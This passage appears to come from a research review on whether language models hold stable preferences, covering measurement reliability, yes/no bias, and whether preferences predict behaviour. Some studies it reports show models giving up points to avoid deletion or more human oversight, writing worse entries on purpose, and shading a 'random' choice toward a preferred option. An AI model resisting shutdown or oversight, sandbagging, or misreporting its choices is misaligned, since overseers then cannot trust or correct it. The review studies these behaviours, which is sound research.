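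To measure how stable one model's own ordering is, we should also count the part it shares with other models. The stable variance is then 0.1883 + 0.0279 = 0.2162, and the variance that depends on the instrument is 0.3124 + 0.1963 = 0.5087. With five repeats, reliability is 0.27 for one instrument and 0.65 for five, and 11 instruments would be enough to reach 0.80. One instrument is still a poor guide, but a much better one than we would conclude from the 0.096 figure.

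The instruments also measure different things. Level 5 of human oversight need not be as bad as level 5 of repetitive work, so a ramp can order these outcomes differently from a forced choice without contradicting it. Putting the scores on a common scale doesn't make them measure the same thing, and it can magnify small differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an exchange rate of exactly zero in 96% of its answers, so the other 4% determined its whole profile on that instrument. That distortion doesn't explain the overall result, because the instrument-dependent share stayed between 81% and 93% whichever instrument Hung removed.

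The analysis excluded three of the eight models because it needs a score in every cell. Hermes 3 often gave malformed or unfinished answers, and Llama 3.1 70B also had gaps. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions and gave zero for every exchange rate that could be scored. Refusing to trade such outcomes might be a stable position, but this method cannot count it.

Reliability also varied by outcome, from 0.894 for human oversight to zero for weight deletion, memory, reduced computing power and leaving a distressing conversation. These figures are rough because they come from only five models. A zero means the models did not differ consistently, and Hung warns against reading it as indifference.

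### Separating a stance from the form of the answer

A yes/no answer combines a verdict, a word and a position on the page. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates the effects of these three using 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas. It tests ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with different reasoning settings making 23 configurations in total. Each dilemma is a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and following the rule.

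Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" in 30% of trials and no to "Do you oppose?" in 80%. Both answers support the action, so a model with a settled view should give them equally often. The two rates yield two measures:

stance = 0.30 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.10

pull toward "yes" = 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50

A preference for the word "no" lowers the first rate and raises the second, so it cancels out of the sum. The model's stance affects both rates in the same way, so it cancels out of the difference. Here the model slightly favours the action but has a strong bias toward answering "no".

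The pull could still come from the order in which the prompt lists the two answers. Huang therefore asked for "yes or no" in half of the versions and "no or yes" in the other half:

word effect = (pull with "yes" first + pull with "no" first) / 2

position effect = (pull with "yes" first − pull with "no" first) / 2

With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever answer came last. The pull was −0.91 with "yes" first, and Huang's reported word effect of −0.70 and position effect of −0.21 imply a pull of −0.49 with "no" first. If asked only one yes/no question per action, the model would have looked firmly for or against many actions, depending on the verb in the question. Turning reasoning on moved the pull 0.70 closer to zero.

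Huang also replaced the answer words with letters, such as A for yes and B for no, and varied which letter meant yes and which option came first. Averaging over these versions removes the effects of letter and position and leaves any attraction to the affirmative verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off had a pull of only −0.08 in the ordinary test but an attraction of +0.42 to the affirmative verdict in the lettered one, which an evaluator who only reversed the question would have missed.

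That attraction depends on the wording too. When Huang replaced the "approve" and "oppose" questions with one question about each course of action, the attraction fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer clearly different from zero. GPT-5.6 Luna therefore probably has no general attraction to affirmative answers. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* that yes/no answers were particularly likely to become inconsistent when an antonym replaced a word in the question.

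Huang ran two further tests without yes/no answers. In one, models rated how acceptable each course of action was, in 24 versions that varied the scale, its direction and the wording. The stance is the rating of the greater-good action minus the rating of the alternative. In the other, models stated in their own words what they would do, and two judge models classified the decisions. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored. The free-text decisions matched the ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87 across 21 configurations, and matched the yes/no answers equally well once Huang had cancelled the effects of word and position. So even a model with a large pull toward a word or position can have a stance that also appears in other formats.

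### Why one study recovers a stance

Huang's reliability figures include the ordering that models share, while Hung's 0.096 leaves it out. The closest comparison is therefore between Huang's 0.79 to 0.97 for a single rating format and Hung's 0.27 for a model's whole ordering. That gap is smaller than the one with 0.096, but still large.

The median correlation of 0.87 also doesn't show that the stances are distinctive. The models ordered the dilemmas in broadly similar ways, so one model's free-text decisions might match another model's ratings nearly as well as its own. Huang found that when a model departed from the shared ordering, it did so consistently across rating formats, which is better evidence of a distinctive stance.

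Huang's formats are also more alike, since all of them ask about the same two courses of action in the same story, whereas Hung compared choices between outcomes with exchange rates and stopping points in a game. This is probably the main reason the results differ. The subject matter may also contribute, because models may have learned the usual verdicts on well-known moral dilemmas but are less likely to have learned a standard answer about losing their memory. Asking for ratings and free-text decisions on Hung's 15 outcomes would separate the effect of the formats from that of the subject.

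Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found only a weak correlation between the values that five small models expressed in short reactions and in long responses. Changing the number of arguments requested in the long responses also changed the values expressed. Huang's free-text prompt asked for one decision, which leaves less room for the answer to vary.

Allowing neutral answers can change the result too. *Mind the Gap* compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the ranking implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models could answer "equal" or "depends" while comparing values directly, the correlation between the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to 0.7, probably because this excluded its weakest preferences. When neutral answers were allowed in the dilemmas as well, the correlation for many models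 fell to around zero or below. Many models then chose neutral answers so often that few decisions were left to compare, so the low correlations don't show that they acted against their stated values.

### Coherence in a game for points

Hung's numbered ramp comes from *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), which used it to test eight models. The model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Choosing 3 also brought an unwelcome outcome, such as less computing power, more human oversight or deletion, at a level from 0 to 10. In a sixth category, choosing 2 brought free time. Each level had 50 responses.

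Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and category counted as coherent. In one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro gradually gave up the points as restrictions on its capabilities grew. The other four were abrupt switches, by GPT-4o on computing power and by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on deletion. Opus 4.1 gave up the points at any risk of deletion, and Sonnet 4.5 only when the risk reached 50%. Another 17 combinations showed what Mikaelson and colleagues call a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none.

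The count of five probably understates how orderly the choices were. A model's choices counted as coherent only if they never moved in the wrong direction from one level to the next. As with the graded outcomes, an orderly model can break this rule by chance alone, even with 50 responses per level. Sonnet 4.5's response to capability restrictions counted as weak, although its choices went from one extreme to the other and its estimated switching point was near the middle of the scale.

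A model can have coherent preferences without making a trade-off. In 14 of the 26 combinations, choices did not change between levels. The prompt said that the goal was to maximise points, so a model that always took them may have put that goal first. Constant choices give no information about how strong a model's preference against the outcome is.

Mikaelson and colleagues also considered that a model might avoid deletion or restrictions only to keep earning points in later rounds, so they repeated the test after telling the models that this was the final round. GPT-5's response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant, which they take as partial support for this explanation. But the slope changed only from −0.20 to −0.16, and the new test had 10 responses per level instead of 50, which could explain most of the loss of significance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly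 changed in the final round, which is better evidence that it was not protecting future points.

### From stated preferences to behaviour

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences in tasks that did not ask about them. They first had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and rank 36 of them directly. The two orderings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 in every model. They then gave the models the other tasks in separate conversations.

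| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among recipients | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients in all five models |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, less accurate in one, no clear effect in two |
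| Carrying out longer tasks with software tools | No significant effect in any model |

The results for advice are weaker evidence than their high correlations suggest, because asking which recipient a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. The refusals are more informative, since the prompt did not ask for them. However, safety training might give a controversial recipient both a low ranking and more refusals, without one causing the other.

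Where accuracy did depend on the recipient, the effect was small. One model answered 89.5% of the reading questions correctly for its most preferred recipients and 88.9% for its least preferred. On the longer tasks, which involved research and computer security, Slama and colleagues compared only ten recipients and could have missed an effect of that size. They suggest that training to be helpful may override the preferences, or that the preferences are learned associations with little influence on behaviour.

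In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a stronger test of whether preferences affect effort. They fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fit. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was one the model had ranked either high or low. Judge models compared the entries without seeing the outcomes.

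The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). A direct appeal to do well raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the models could have written better. They wrote worse when winning would fund a harmful cause, with a win rate of 40.5% against entries with no sponsor. The consequences of winning could therefore affect quality, but a model's own ranking of ordinary outcomes had little or no effect. This is good evidence that a ranking need not act as an incentive, though the same can be true of a human translator, who may prefer one client's cause and still translate equally well for both.

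*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer effect in a task where preferences should not have mattered. Models rated 100 leisure activities and were later given pairs of them and asked to pick one from each pair at random. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it chose each activity. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could read a clock to get an unpredictable number, and to 0.14 when it could toss a virtual coin. With the clock, models often decided which activity the number selected only after seeing it, so they could still end up with the one they preferred.

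Output probability could explain part of the 0.82, since popular activities may be both more highly rated and more likely as text. It less naturally explains a rule that changes to suit a preferred activity. Betley and colleagues also considered whether the models were choosing what was best for the user. The ratings usually predicted the choices better than separate estimates of the user's welfare did, but the ratings and estimates were too similar to rule out this explanation. In an exploratory test, models also tried more times to complete a failing money transfer for some recipients than for others.

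*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used answers to preference questions to predict what models would do in the final round of several games. The predicted and observed results differed most consistently in the model's own payoff. Planning for later rounds cannot explain this difference, because no rounds remained.

### What it takes to have a preference

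Whether these results show preferences depends partly on what a preference is. On interpretationist views, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended, a system has a preference if attributing that preference to it is part of the best way to explain and predict its choices across situations, whatever its internal workings. On other views, such as Jerry Fodor's, a preference must be an internal state that represents an outcome and helps to cause the choices. On these views, two systems could make the same choices even though only one of them has the preference.

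An interpretationist could credit the models in Slama and colleagues' study with preferences about recipients, because these predict advice and refusals in separate conversations, but the lack of a clear effect on longer tasks would limit the claim. The best interpretation might be that the models also have a stronger preference for doing the user's task well, or only that they rank recipients when giving advice. Zhou and Ackerman's result supports the second, narrower interpretation, since a direct appeal improved the writing but a preferred outcome did not.

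Correlations between rankings and refusals do not show that the same state produces both, so someone who thinks of preferences as internal causes would need other evidence. Researchers would have to find internal activity that represents a recipient as better or worse, change it, and see whether the rankings, advice and refusals change together. Slama and colleagues suggest experiments of this kind as future work. If such a state existed but did not affect essay quality, that would show only that it has little influence on writing, not that the model lacks the preference.

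Neither view treats a change of answer between formats as decisive, and human preferences show why. In a Las Vegas casino, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered gamblers two bets:

- Bet A: an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- Bet B: a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when naming a selling price, most people priced B higher, including most of those who had chosen A. People seem to give more weight to the amount they can win when naming a price, and to the chance of winning when choosing. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argued that people often construct a preference when they answer instead of looking up one they already have.

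Hung's comparison of forced choices with exchange rates resembles this contrast between choosing and pricing. If people can have preferences despite such reversals, so might a model. A preference constructed on the spot can still cause a choice, and an interpretationist can attribute a stable tendency to construct it in a certain way. But the reversals are evidence against coherent preferences in the stricter sense, which requires one ordering to stay the same across question formats.

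Consistent answers also do not prove that a preference existed before the question was asked. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students with the highest numbers offered about $56 on average, and those with the lowest offered about $16. Nearly all of them valued the keyboard more than a trackball, so their prices were consistent with one another even though an irrelevant number had helped to set the overall level.

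A model's forced choices could fit a set of utilities just as well even if something arbitrary in the first prompt had set the starting point. But an arbitrary starting level cannot explain Hung's result, because rescaling the scores had already removed differences in overall level. The order of the outcomes changed between instruments, as it did in the casino. Hung did not test people on the five instruments, so we don't know whether people's orderings would agree any better.
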